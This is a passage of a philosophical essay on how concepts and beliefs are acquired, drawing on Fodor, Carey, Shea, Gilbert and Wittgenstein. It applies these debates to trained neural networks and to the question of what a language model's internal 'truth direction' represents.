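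Primitive concepts are a harder case, because the learner cannot assemble them from other concepts. Margolis and Laurence start from Fodor's own theory of what gives a concept its content. Roughly, a concept is about zebras if zebras reliably activate it, and if other things that activate it, such as a horse in bad light, do so only because zebras do. Something in the thinker's head, which they call a sustaining mechanism, has to set up and preserve this causal link. Acquiring a primitive concept means acquiring a sustaining mechanism for it, so the question is whether a person can learn such a mechanism.

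On their account, a child who sees some zebras records their shape, stripes and gait, and associates these with a new mental symbol that similar-looking things will activate from then on. She also tends to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden nature that explains how they look, so if she finds out that a striped animal is a painted horse, she withdraws the label. The symbol therefore depends on zebras and not merely on stripes, even though she never had to frame a hypothesis about what makes something a zebra. The innate part is a general way of forming concepts of natural kinds, which would have given her the concept LION if she had met lions.

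Fodor objected that learning one thing may cause a person to acquire a concept without her learning the concept itself. The ancient Greeks who thought that stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens could still think about stars. Their theory somehow connected them to stars, but because it was false, it could hardly have been their evidence for what the concept of a star applies to. Fodor would say that they acquired the concept through learning the theory, without learning the concept.

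Margolis and Laurence answer that one clear case of learning is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and that the child's connection to zebras is not accidental. She has accurate information about zebras, got it from zebras, and processed it with mechanisms whose function is to form concepts of kinds. I find no flaw in this as a reply to the claim that nobody can learn a new concept. But it relies on an intuitive sense of what is accidental, and when Fodor asked for a definition of learning, they said they had none. Their worked example also covers only natural kinds. They believe similar accounts are possible for other concepts, but a concept like JUSTICE would need a quite different mechanism.

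### Counting and the charge of circularity

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, the psychologist Susan Carey proposes a way children could acquire concepts that go beyond anything they started with. According to Carey, infants have two innate systems for number, neither of which can represent exactly 17. One keeps track of individual objects by giving each its own symbol in working memory, but it works only for small sets. The other represents the approximate size of a set by a quantity that grows with it. Its ability to distinguish two sets depends on the ratio of their sizes, so it can easily tell 10 from 20 but not 20 from 21.

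Carey calls the process that takes children further "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In the case of counting it goes roughly as follows:

1. The child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as a string of sounds in a fixed order. The words are placeholders, whose order she knows but whose meaning she doesn't.
2. She connects the first few words with small sets that she can already hold in memory.
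3. She notices a parallel. Going from one of these words to the next matches adding one object to the set.
4. She extends the parallel to the rest of the list, so that each word stands for a set with one more object than the word before it. "Seventeen" now has an exact meaning for her.

Words that a learner doesn't yet understand can help them learn a new concept, because the relations between the words are informative. Clatterbuck and Gentry use an example from the philosopher Ned Block, who learned "force = mass × acceleration" at school before he understood the terms. A pupil in that position already knows that if the force stays the same and the mass goes up, the acceleration goes down, and that the words' meanings must fit this relation.

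The philosopher Georges Rey objects to the third step. He argues that to notice an analogy between two things, one has to represent what they have in common. In both the list and the sets, each item is one more than the last, and a child who can represent this already has the concept that the analogy was supposed to give her. Rey thinks children have the capacity to express number concepts all along, and that bootstrapping only brings it into use.

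Carey replies, as Rule and Piantadosi report, that "possessing" a concept in Rey's sense is unproblematic but empty. If children possess every concept that their minds could express, even the firmest opponent of innate ideas will agree that all concepts are innate. This seems right to me. An untrained network, for example, could reach any weights its design permits, so in Rey's sense it would possess every concept that any training could give it. But Carey's answer doesn't explain how a child gets from the sets to the list, and critics have complained that her account leaves this vague.

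Clatterbuck and Gentry try to fill the gap with simple algorithms from machine learning. They treat objects as points in a space whose dimensions are features such as height and weight, and assume that a natural concept picks out a region without dents or holes, so that anything lying between two members is also a member. Suppose one group of objects lies at (1, 0) and (0, −1) and another at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The first group lies in the middle of the second, so no straight line separates them. Now define a new feature

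z = x² + y²

The boundary z = 5 separates the first group, which has z = 1, from the second, which has z = 9. If the learner then adopts z as a basic dimension, groups that made no sense before become natural. In another example, an algorithm finds that height and weight rise together in humans and giraffes, and replaces both with one dimension, which we might call bulk. Nobody had to define bulk beforehand, so a learner can arrive at a shared structure without first representing it.

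That answers Rey's claim that this is impossible, but the new features may not be new in the sense Fodor cared about, since anyone with the concepts of x, y, squaring and adding can define z. Clatterbuck and Gentry concede that, mathematically, changing the space may be no different from drawing a more complicated boundary in the old one, but reply that the change affects what the learner finds natural to group together afterwards. So their examples show that a learner's stock of easy concepts can change radically, but not that a learner can acquire a concept the old features could not express.

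### Whether the power to express thoughts can grow

Rule and Piantadosi give up the idea that learning must add to what a mind could in principle express. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Some are extremely simple, such as a row of black and white squares updated by eight rules. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, and that concepts are computations. If so, a mind with unlimited time and memory could already express every concept, and learning could not increase the range of concepts it could express.

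Actual minds have limits, though, so learning can let them express thoughts they couldn't express before. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't express a thought that takes six. If it groups three of the symbols into a chunk with its own name, and does the same with the other three, it can express the thought with two symbols. Fodor knew of such limits but thought them irrelevant to his argument, which concerned minds with unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi reply that no one's mind has unlimited resources.

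They also reject the assumption that a concept is either primitive or made of other concepts. A letter in a computer file is made of bits, not simpler letters. Similarly, PAINT might have no definition in words but still be made of simpler computations that are not concepts.

Their most original proposal is that having a concept is a matter of degree:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the amount of information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the amount the learner still has to take from the environment to represent it. One example is a set of word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains roughly 587,000 bits.

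| Program | Bits the user must supply | Share already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | about 587,000 | about 0% |
| One unlabelled button for each of 4,850 sentences | about 52,400 | 91% |
| One unlabelled button for each of 19 chapters | 57 | over 99.9% |

The user of the chapter buttons must choose the right one of 19! possible orders, which takes log₂ 19!, or about 57, bits. For the sentence buttons, Rule and Piantadosi report 36,316 bits and 94%, but they seem to have used the natural logarithm there; the table gives the value in bits. All three programs can express the same texts, so they don't differ in expressive power. On this view, a child learning what a carburettor is resembles a program acquiring better buttons.

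A blow to the head could also lower R(c), so the formula alone doesn't distinguish learning from Fodor's brute causes. Rule and Piantadosi therefore appeal to Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical model of how evidence should change degrees of belief. Picking out a hypothesis with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If evidence raises the probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the number of bits needed falls from 10 to 1. On their account, a concept is learned when rational updating makes it easier to select in this way.

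This ties having a concept closely to believing something, which is awkward because a modern chemist has the concept of phlogiston without believing in it. Rule and Piantadosi could reply that the amount of information needed depends on context, and that in a conversation about the eighteenth century very little is enough to bring phlogiston to mind. Their reliance on computation is a bigger problem. If a concept's content depends partly on causal links to things in the world, as Fodor held, a system could be able to run every computation and still be unable to think about carburettors. They say their argument is neutral between theories of content, but a defender of Fodor's theory would disagree.

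### Shea's networks

Most of Fodor's critics explain a new concept by starting from representations that the learner already has, such as those of stripes or small sets. Shea argues in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that the explanation needn't start from representations at all. He thinks Fodor's reasoning relies on an assumption he calls explanation-by-content, which is that when a psychological process produces a new representation, the step from the old representations to the new one must make sense in light of what they represent, as the step from premises to a conclusion does. Under this assumption, any other way of producing a new representation is merely biological. Shea thinks that some neural networks are counterexamples.

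Fodor objected to these networks, which psychologists call connectionist models. Their defenders said that representations in a network are "distributed", meaning spread over many units. Fodor asked what they are spread over. If the answer is neurons, this is only a claim about how brains implement thoughts. If it is other representations, then the new ones are built from old ones, just as defined concepts are.

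Shea answers that representations can be spread over units that individually represent nothing. He discusses a network that classifies colours. Its designers measured the light reflected from each colour sample at 12 wavelengths, scaled each reading to a number between 0 and 255, and wrote it as eight binary digits, so 211 becomes 11010011. The network therefore has 96 input units, each carrying a 0 or a 1. It would be odd to say that the unit for the third digit of the seventh reading represents anything, although its value varies with the colour of the sample. It carries information in the weak sense that tree rings do, but only patterns across several units represent a quantity of light.

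His main example is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written English into codes for speech sounds. We can follow how its hidden layer, the one between input and output, developed.

Before training, the weights are arbitrary. Each letter, together with its neighbours, produces a pattern of activation in the hidden layer. Because these patterns depend on the letters, they carry some information about whether a letter stands for a vowel. But the patterns for vowels don't form a group, and nothing later in the network responds to vowels as such.

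During training, gradient steps bring the network's codes for sounds closer to the correct ones. Vowel sounds have more in common with each other than with consonants, so it helps if the hidden layer treats the letters that stand for them alike. The training targets don't specify this grouping, because the correct codes describe individual sounds and are applied only at the output.

After training, the hidden-layer patterns fall into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the output layer uses the difference to help choose a sound. Shea applies two theories of content to this result. Fodor's theory implies that the vowel group represents vowels because its connection with vowels is the basic one. Patterns in that group also occur with certain letter shapes, but only because those shapes help to identify vowels. Shea's own theory, which considers how the network uses a state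 and what training selected it for, also implies that the group represents vowels. Both theories imply that the hidden layer had no such representation before training.

Shea concludes that a new representation has appeared without being inferred from, or built out of, earlier ones. The input patterns represent letters, but they don't define VOWEL and contribute to it only as causes, through the information they carry. The explanation is still psychological, and not just about brain tissue or computer chips, because it describes a kind of statistical learning from experience. Fodor's choice between hypothesis testing and brute causation therefore omits this kind of learning.

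The training procedure uses only the numbers in the correct answers, not what those numbers represent. The vowel group did form because it helped the network to produce the right sounds, and "right" depends on what the output codes represent. But if the designers had decided that the same codes stood for colours of paint, every weight would have changed in the same way. Shea also mentions networks that receive no correct answers and find groups in their inputs. One kind can pick out the typical member of a category even though that member never appeared in training.

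A defender of Fodor might say that training is hypothesis testing after all. Rule and Piantadosi explain that each possible setting of a network's weights can be treated as a hypothesis, with the range of settings fixed in advance by the designers. But NETtalk has only one setting of its weights at any moment and doesn't represent the others. So if adjusting weights counts as testing hypotheses, a learner can test a hypothesis without representing it, and premise 3 is false. If it doesn't count, premise 1 is false. Margolis and Laurence similarly argue that a person who tests hypotheses only implicitly need not already have the concept.

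I am less sure that the vowel group represents vowels and not something else, such as a set of letters. Shea admits of another example that the counterfactual claims Fodor's theory depends on are hard to assess. The letter "y" would make a good test, since it stands for a consonant in "yes" and a vowel in "happy". A state should change between the two words if it represents vowels, but not if it represents the letter.

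Even if the group does represent vowels, NETtalk uses it only to pronounce words, and nothing suggests that the network can combine it freely with other representations. So it is a representation but probably not a concept. Shea acknowledges the difference but argues that Fodor's reasoning would apply equally to both, so a new representation is enough to refute the general claim that new representations must come from old ones or be innate. To show that people learn new concepts this way, he needs other cases, and he has argued that children's counting is one. On his account, no inference from what the child already represents explains the leap from adding an object to saying the next word. If he is right, the child doesn't need the representation that Rey was looking for.

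### Learning, and reasons for having a concept

Fodor could accept all of this and still say that NETtalk acquired its vowel group without learning it. In *LOT 2* he already allowed for an automatic jump from stereotypes to concepts. Shea replies by appealing to how the result depends on the experience, using a theory of how babies come to recognise faces. Within half an hour of birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face, a preference that is probably innate. This preference gives a second system many views of faces, from which it gradually learns which features belong to the same person, so that in time the baby can recognise a particular person, such as John.

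If seeing John merely triggered an innate concept in a baby, it would be a coincidence that John triggered the concept of John. Learning explains the match, because the baby gets the information about John's face from John's face, and evolution couldn't have supplied it. Shea therefore counts a process as learning if it is psychological and extracts information from the environment. Margolis and Laurence's example of acquiring the concept of a zebra meets the same condition, since encountering lions instead would have produced a different concept.

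By this standard, NETtalk learned, and so do language models, as long as what a state represents depends in the right way on the training data. But if an engineer copies a trained network's weights into an untrained one, the second network gets all the first one's representations without learning any of them, much like the person in Fodor's brain surgery example. I think this is a reasonable way to use the word "learning". Someone who insists that learning must be rational can reserve the word for inference, but they still need another name for the real difference between training and copying.

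Fodor was right that the learners in Shea's cases lack reasons of their own. When a person draws a conclusion, the premises are her reasons for it, and she can often state them. NETtalk has no such reasons for dividing letters into vowels and consonants. We can explain the division by the errors it removed, but the network did not reason from those errors to the division. Margolis and Laurence suggest that concept learning may not need reasons of this kind. It may be enough that the learner's mechanisms reliably produce concepts that fit her surroundings, whether or not she can tell that they do.

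A network's surroundings are its training data, so by this standard a model trained only on chemistry books from 1750 could learn a representation of phlogiston as properly as another model learns one of oxygen.

The same holds for the hypothetical bank's loan model. If finetuning on past decisions produced a state that represents an applicant's district, it did so because the state helped to reproduce those decisions. The model never reasoned that districts are relevant to credit, so if an auditor asks why it distinguishes between them, it may give a sensible answer, but that answer can't be a report of earlier reasoning.

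## Whether acceptance comes before judgement

A child can acquire the concept of a zebra without having reasons for it, but accepting a claim seems different. Most people assume they first understand a claim, then consider whether it is true, and only then accept or reject it. If acceptance always required considering whether a claim is true, training alone could never make a learner accept anything, because training doesn't include that step. Philosophers have disagreed about the order of these steps since the seventeenth century, and psychologists began testing it seriously around 1990.

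### Descartes, Spinoza and Fodor

René Descartes held that understanding a claim and accepting it are separate acts. In his *Meditations* (1641), the intellect presents an idea, and the will then affirms it, denies it or withholds judgement. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) gives the example of someone who hears that soft cheese can lure an armadillo from a thicket. On Descartes' view, she at first has the idea in mind with no opinion about whether it is true.

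Baruch Spinoza denied that a mind can understand a claim without affirming it. In the *Ethics* (1677), he imagines a mind that perceives nothing except a winged horse. That mind would take the horse to be present because it would have no cause for doubt. Steinberg (2022), in *Spinoza’s Dynamic Theory of Mind in the 21st Century*, explains that for Spinoza, doubt requires a second idea that is incompatible with the first and stronger. The sun looks close even to an astronomer, but her idea of its true distance overpowers the impression. The theory that psychologists now call "Spinozan" keeps the order of events, with automatic acceptance first and effortful rejection later, but mostly leaves out this contest between ideas.

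Gilbert and colleagues compare the two models to two ways of running a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red label on every novel and a blue label on every factual book. A Spinozan librarian labels only the novels, which saves a lot of work if most books are factual, but she will mistake a new novel for a factual book until she has read it. Both librarians give the same answers about every book once they have finished labelling, so one can find out which system a library uses only by interrupting the librarian before she has dealt with a new book.

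Jerry Fodor sided with Descartes about belief. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he distinguishes input systems, such as vision, from central cognition. An input system uses only limited information, which is why two lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Central cognition, which decides what to believe, can use anything the person knows. *Thinking is Believing* (Mandelbaum, 2014) quotes Fodor's description of central systems, which compare information from the senses with what is in memory to arrive at the best available hypothesis.

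Fodor thought central cognition is very hard to explain because any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, and because how well a claim is supported depends on the whole body of beliefs it would join. A juror who hears that the defendant was in Lisbon that night may need to consider flight times, the witness's debts, and a remark she heard the day before. Nobody has a good explanation of how a mind finds the relevant facts without searching through everything it believes. Fodor therefore describes what belief-fixing should achieve much more clearly than how a mind could do it.

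### Gilbert's experiments

In the first experiment in the 1990 paper, 35 students at the University of Texas read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" on a computer screen for eight seconds each. Gilbert and colleagues told them that the first noun was a Hopi word, but it was a nonsense word, so the students could not use anything they already knew. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared for three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after this word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" with "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

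| Answer in the later test | True, no tone | True, tone | False, no tone | False, tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Reversed (true for false, or false for true) | 22% | 17% | 21% | 33% |
| Anything else (by subtraction) | 23% | 25% | 24% | 32% |

The tone made students worse at remembering that a sentence was false, but no worse at remembering that one was true. Descartes' model does not predict this difference, whereas a Spinozan mind would already have accepted every sentence and would need extra time only to reject the false ones. But the table gives the Spinozan model less support than people often suppose. Correct answers on false sentences fell by 20 percentage points, while "true" answers rose by only 12. The other 8 points went to noncommittal answers, as Descartes' model would predict. The rise in "true" answers also fell just short of statistical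 significance (p = 0.067), and the tone interrupted only two false sentences for each student.

Gilbert and colleagues have some evidence that students were not guessing "true" when unsure. When the test included sentences the students had never seen, they wrongly called 8% of them false and only 3% true. They also hesitated no longer when they called an interrupted false sentence true than when they made the same mistake about an uninterrupted one.

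The second experiment tested whether people can avoid the error by expecting a falsehood. Twenty women watched a videotape of smiling men and were told that some of the men were only pretending to be happy. The word "true" or "false" appeared either just before or just after each face. In the 18 usable cases, interruption hardly affected memory for sincere smiles (60% correct without it, 65% with it) but reduced correct answers about false smiles from 65% to 35%. Knowing in advance that a smile was false did not help. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to start out sceptical even when they have good reason to.

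Those numbers have a simpler reading. The women had only two possible answers, so 35% correct on interrupted false smiles means that they called 65% of them sincere, the same share as for interrupted true smiles. The tone seems to have made them forget the labels, after which they judged most smiles to be sincere. Automatic acceptance would explain this, but so would a habit of guessing that a smiling man is happy. The first experiment used unfamiliar faces and response times to check for guessing, but this one included neither.

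In the third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, including that it has white fur. They then had to read more sentences as quickly as possible, without judging them. Some were false, such as "Glarks have brown fur". Having read a false sentence made students more likely to call it true when they had to judge it about ten seconds later.

Remembering whether a statement was labelled true or false is not the same as believing it, so Gilbert's later paper with Tafarodi and Malone, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), looked at decisions. Participants read crime reports that scrolled across a screen, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime sound worse for some participants and excused it for others. Some participants were also distracted by having to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits.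 Everyone then recommended a prison sentence. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays about reasoning, undistracted participants recommended an average of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted participants recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it sound worse.

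This is better evidence of belief, because people used the false statements as premises. A defender of Descartes can still say that the distracted readers never properly registered which statements were red. They would then have judged the statements, as Descartes thought, but without knowing which were false, and people generally expect a crime report to be accurate.

### Mandelbaum's reflex

Mandelbaum, a philosopher, turns Gilbert's findings into a general theory of how minds work. He holds that a person believes every proposition that comes to mind, whether its source is speech, perception or her own imagination. In his view, acceptance is a reflex, and her other beliefs do not affect it, so it works rather like one of Fodor's input systems. Rejecting a proposition takes effort, uses a different system, and is possible only once she has accepted it. For example, a person must believe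 that glarks have brown fur before she can think that they do not.

One objection to automatic acceptance is that people can consider the proposition that dogs are made of paper and feel certain they don't believe it. Mandelbaum replies that people are poor judges of what they believe. He distinguishes accepting a proposition, which happens automatically and often unconsciously, from endorsing it, which a person does deliberately. On this view, someone who denies that dogs are made of paper is reporting what she endorses. He also holds that belief comes in degrees, and claims that automatic acceptance raises confidence enough to affect behaviour when combined with suitable desires.

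He accepts that people will therefore hold many contradictory beliefs. *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021) explains that defenders of the theory account for this by supposing that a mind stores its beliefs in separate fragments, which are activated in different situations. A person can then believe a claim in one fragment and its opposite in another without noticing the conflict. This account is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If somebody sincerely denies a claim and acts as though it were false, a Spinozan can still say that she believes it in an inactive fragment.

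Some of Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from experiments in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes. The experimenters invented the participants' scores, telling some that they had got 24 of 25 right and others only 7. Even after the experimenters admitted this, the participants still thought they were better or worse than average at the task. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff warned their participants before the task that the scores would be false, and the scores still influenced them. This suggests that the effect isn't only due to beliefs being hard to give up.

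Mandelbaum uses this result to argue against a milder explanation, that people follow a rule of thumb to trust what they hear. People can usually drop a rule of thumb when they know it doesn't apply, and these participants did know. But his own account is inconsistent. He says they failed to reject the scores because the experiment moved too fast and left them without the mental energy to do so. On the next page, arguing against the rule of thumb, he says they had as much time as they liked. If they did have time, he too has to explain why they kept a belief they knew to be baseless.

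If Mandelbaum is right, the first step in forming a belief is neither rational nor irrational. Bongiorno repeats an example from Levy and Mandelbaum (2014), in which a brick falls on someone's head and leaves her believing that the universe contains only ten planets. Fodor used a similar example of acquiring a concept without learning it. He would have been unhappy to see it applied to belief formation, which he considered the clearest case of a process that depends on evidence.

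### Evidence that people can hold back

The sentences in Gilbert's first experiment were uninformative when false. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing about twyrins, whereas learning that George does not own a television tells you something about George. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this mattered. They showed 20 Princeton students faces with statements such as "this person owns a television", each marked true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with a tone. As in Gilbert's experiment, interruption made students worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only when the statement was uninformative if false.

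Hasson and colleagues think that when a statement's being false is informative, people store what that implies, for example that George is an unusual and perhaps bookish man. Only when it implies nothing useful do people have to store the original sentence and mark it as false, and an interruption can then make them lose the mark.

Mandelbaum has two replies. A person cannot know whether a statement would be informative if false until she has considered it, so he asks what attitude she has towards it in the meantime. He also thinks students probably spent longer thinking about a man with no television than about a man who doesn't drink tea at breakfast, and so remembered the man with no television better.

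The first reply assumes that the difference arises when students understand a statement, but the test measured what they remembered afterwards. They could have suspended judgement about every statement and then stored the two kinds differently. The second reply may well be correct, but it weakens Gilbert's evidence. If remembering that something is false depends on how interesting it was, forgetting that a twyrin isn't a doctor hardly shows that anyone first believed it was one.

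A second experiment by Hasson and colleagues did not depend on later recall. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". They then saw a string of letters and had to decide quickly whether it was an English word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought its meaning to mind. Students recognised words like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average if they knew the statement was true, in 721 if they knew it was false, and in 698 if they did not yet know either way. If people accepted unlabelled statements by default, the average for those statements should have been close to the average for true ones.

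A Spinozan might answer that the label "true" adds confidence to a belief that already exists. The experiment can't rule this out, because it did not measure how fast students recognised the same words after an unrelated statement. But unless we can measure the strength of the initial belief independently, this answer would make the theory compatible with almost any response time.

Later attempts to repeat Gilbert's work have also had mixed results. Bongiorno reports that Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) ran similar experiments and found something very different. Other studies point the opposite way, including some in which repeating a statement made it seem truer even when it contradicted a well-known fact.

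Dan Sperber and colleagues make a more general objection in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). Liars could easily exploit listeners who believed whatever they heard, and it would stop being worthwhile to listen. They argue that people have therefore developed ways of checking both the source of a claim and how well its content fits what they already believe. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before. On this view, a listener has to trust a speaker provisionally to work out what she means, but that trust is not yet belief. Gilbert's students had no reason to care what a twyrin was, so the experiment did not prompt them to check what they were told about it.

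Spinozans can accept nearly all of this and say that vigilance works on beliefs a person has already formed. A listener who believes a lie for half a second and then rejects it is hardly easier to exploit than one who never believed it. Steinberg also mentions that small children are credulous and learn to use negation late.

Researchers still disagree about whether that half-second counts as belief. A state that disappears before anything can use it is hardly a belief-like representation. The state that lengthened the prison sentences comes much closer, since it affected a decision. Gilbert's results are fairly good evidence that people who lack the time or attention to deal with a correction often keep using the claim it was meant to correct. The results do not establish that understanding always includes belief.

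### Wittgenstein on training

Ludwig Wittgenstein also thought that acceptance comes first, but he was interested in what a person must already have learned before she can question anything, not in how the mind handles each sentence.

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who brings the right stone. In sections 5 and 6 he describes how a child would learn such a language. The teacher points, says the word, has the child repeat it and fetch the stone, and encourages or corrects her. Wittgenstein calls this *Abrichtung*, a German word normally used for training animals. The teacher can't explain what "slab" means, because the child doesn't yet have the words to understand an explanation. The child also can't doubt what the teacher tells her, because to wonder whether this thing is really called a slab, she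 would already have to know what it is for a thing to have a name.

In *On Certainty*, notes from the years just before his death in 1951, Wittgenstein extends the idea to knowledge of the world. A person inherits her picture of the world rather than satisfying herself that it is correct, and it is the background against which she distinguishes true from false (section 94). She learns to make judgements by learning many particular ones and how they connect, not by learning rules (section 140). A pupil who studies the Battle of Hastings also comes to take it for granted that the earth existed in 1066, though perhaps nobody tells her so. If she kept interrupting the lesson to ask whether it did, she would be showing that she had not yet learned how historians settle questions, not that she was unusually rigorous.

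This is consistent with the findings of Hasson and colleagues. Wittgenstein could agree that an educated adult can consider a claim about George's television and suspend judgement. His point is that suspending judgement is a skill that people learn late and exercise only by leaving much else unquestioned.

This seems to leave the learner with no independent basis for criticising what she has learned, because her training gave her both her beliefs and the standards by which she recognises a mistake. Wittgenstein discusses people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist (sections 609 to 612). He suggests that when we call them wrong, we are using our own practice as a base from which to attack theirs, and that at some point we run out of reasons and can only try to persuade them. A child who grew up among these people would apparently have no way to discover anything to criticise.

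One answer is that a learner can question any particular belief, though not all of them at once. Wittgenstein compared a picture of the world to a river whose bed also shifts, though more slowly than the water. One belief that he said he and his contemporaries did not seriously question was that nobody had ever been to the moon. People gave up that belief in 1969, relying on physics and testimony that they continued to trust. The philosopher Otto Neurath had earlier compared science to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

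Training can also teach people to correct mistakes. A child who learns the word "slab" learns that she can get it wrong, and soon that other people can too. Later she learns to ask "How do you know?", and she can ask her teachers this as well. John McDowell argues similarly in *Mind and World* (1994) that a proper upbringing makes a person responsive to reasons, including reasons to change what she was taught. The oracle's followers can also question it whenever it promises rain and none comes, because it has then failed by their own standards.

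These answers show that a trained learner can come to criticize her training. Whether she does depends on what the training contained. If her teachers punished every question and explained away every failed prediction, she might never learn how to criticize what they taught her.

### What each account predicts of a learner that is only trained

Suppose the bank finetunes its loan model on files that include letters accusing shopkeepers in one district of hiding their debts. A note after each letter states that the bank investigated the allegation and found it false.

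If Descartes was right, the model can learn what the letters allege without accepting or rejecting it. To do either, it would also need the ability to assess claims, which a learner that is only trained may lack. If it has that ability, anything that interferes with its assessments should impair its acceptance of true claims as much as its rejection of false ones.

On the Spinozan theory, a model that has learned to represent the allegation accepts it by default. The notes will help only if the model has also learned some way to reject claims, and rejection should fail first when the model is small or has little opportunity to process the note. The model should then treat refuted allegations as true more often than it treats confirmed ones as false. In Spinoza's own version, repeating that the allegation is false should do less good than training the model on a detailed, well-supported account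 of what the shopkeepers actually owe.

Fodor's account implies that the effect of the letters should depend on everything else the model has learned about shopkeepers, debts and banks, so the same letters might convince one model and not another. But the training rule changes the output scores more for a sentence the model did not expect than for one it did, whereas a thinker of Fodor's kind would be especially reluctant to accept the unexpected sentence. If a model does weigh claims against each other, it must use abilities it acquired earlier in training. One way to test for this would be to train the model on plausible and implausible false claims and see whether it accepts the plausible ones more easily, as Fodor would expect.

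Wittgenstein would look at what the model does with notes of this kind. If changing a recommendation whenever a note withdrew an allegation was useful in training, the model may have acquired something like the practice of taking a claim back. Otherwise the note is only more text to predict. He would also expect the model's most basic assumptions, such as that a debt does not vanish overnight, to come from no particular document and to be hard to change one sentence at a time. But the child in his example learns the word "slab" by fetching slabs for people who need them and who object when she brings the wrong stone. It is an open question whether a learner that has only predicted text takes part in such a practice, and so whether it has a picture of the world in his sense.

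## What gives a trained internal state its content

Before asking whether a model accepts a claim, we need to know what its internal states are about. Suppose researchers run a language model on a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and find a direction in its activations along which nearly all the true statements score high and nearly all the false ones score low. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar direction in small transformers. The direction could represent truth, but the true statements also differ from the false ones in other ways. People probably assert the true ones more often, a reliable speaker would be more likely to say them, and they probably resemble the training text more closely. The direction could represent any of these properties instead.

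A theory of content explains why a state represents one thing and not another. For example, it would explain why a thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms and not sunshine or flying pigs (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Why correlation is not enough

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with. One problem is that a direction in a network's activations may correlate with truth even if nothing later in the network uses it. The direction would then carry information about truth only in the sense that tree rings carry information about a tree's age.

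The other problem for a correlation theory is explaining error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with an example from Jerry Fodor. Dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state then misrepresents the horse as a dog. Yet the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if that were its content, there would be no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Similarly, if a model's truth direction is active on "humans use only ten per cent of their brains", a correlation theorist would have to say that the direction represents "true, or a popular myth". The model could never be wrong, because every apparent mistake would become part of the content.

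Agreement between models doesn't solve this. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which holds that large models come to organise their inputs alike because they are all approximating one reality. To test for this agreement, they measured how similar one model's internal states are for each pair of inputs, then checked whether another model's states are similar for the same pairs. Landau and Keren object that this can't tell us what any state represents, because two models trained on the same myths might both group them with the facts. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who later showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger's team controlled for this, much of the reported agreement disappeared, though some local similarities remained.

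### Inputs that separate the readings

To distinguish the four readings of the truth direction, researchers need statements for which the readings lead to different predictions. In the table, "high" means the direction should be active if the reading is right and the model has made no mistake.

| Statement | True | Widely asserted | What a reliable speaker would say | Like the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
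| Canberra is the capital of Australia | high | high | high | high |
| Humans use only ten per cent of their brains | low | high | low | high |
| A village's correct population in 1801, printed in one old census book | high | low | high | high |
| A well-known fact in badly garbled spelling | high | high | high | low |
| "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", for a model trained on text from 1950 | low | high | high | high |

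Only the last statement separates truth from what a reliable speaker would say. Biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 for decades, until researchers counted 46 in the 1950s. Such cases are hard to find for a model trained on today's text, because nobody knows which of today's expert opinions are wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on old text, or on an artificial world whose facts they control.

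Even with a complete set of results, we would need a theory of content to determine what the direction represents. If it is active on the claim about chromosomes, it may correctly represent what reliable speakers say, or it may represent truth and misrepresent this claim. A direction that was active on every myth and inactive on every obscure fact would be a very poor candidate for representing truth, but to rule it out we need a principle for deciding which activations are errors.

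### Functions as a standard of error

The American philosopher Fred Dretske based his account of content on information. Smoke means fire only if there is a fire, so natural signs like this can't be false. Feser (2010) explains how Dretske allowed for error, using the example of a doorbell. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, we still take it to mean that somebody is at the door, because its function is to indicate this. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske thought that nature also produces functions. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them.

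If someone holds a bar magnet over the water and the bacteria swim up, it isn't obvious that their sensors have failed. The sensors failed if their function is to indicate water with little oxygen, but worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

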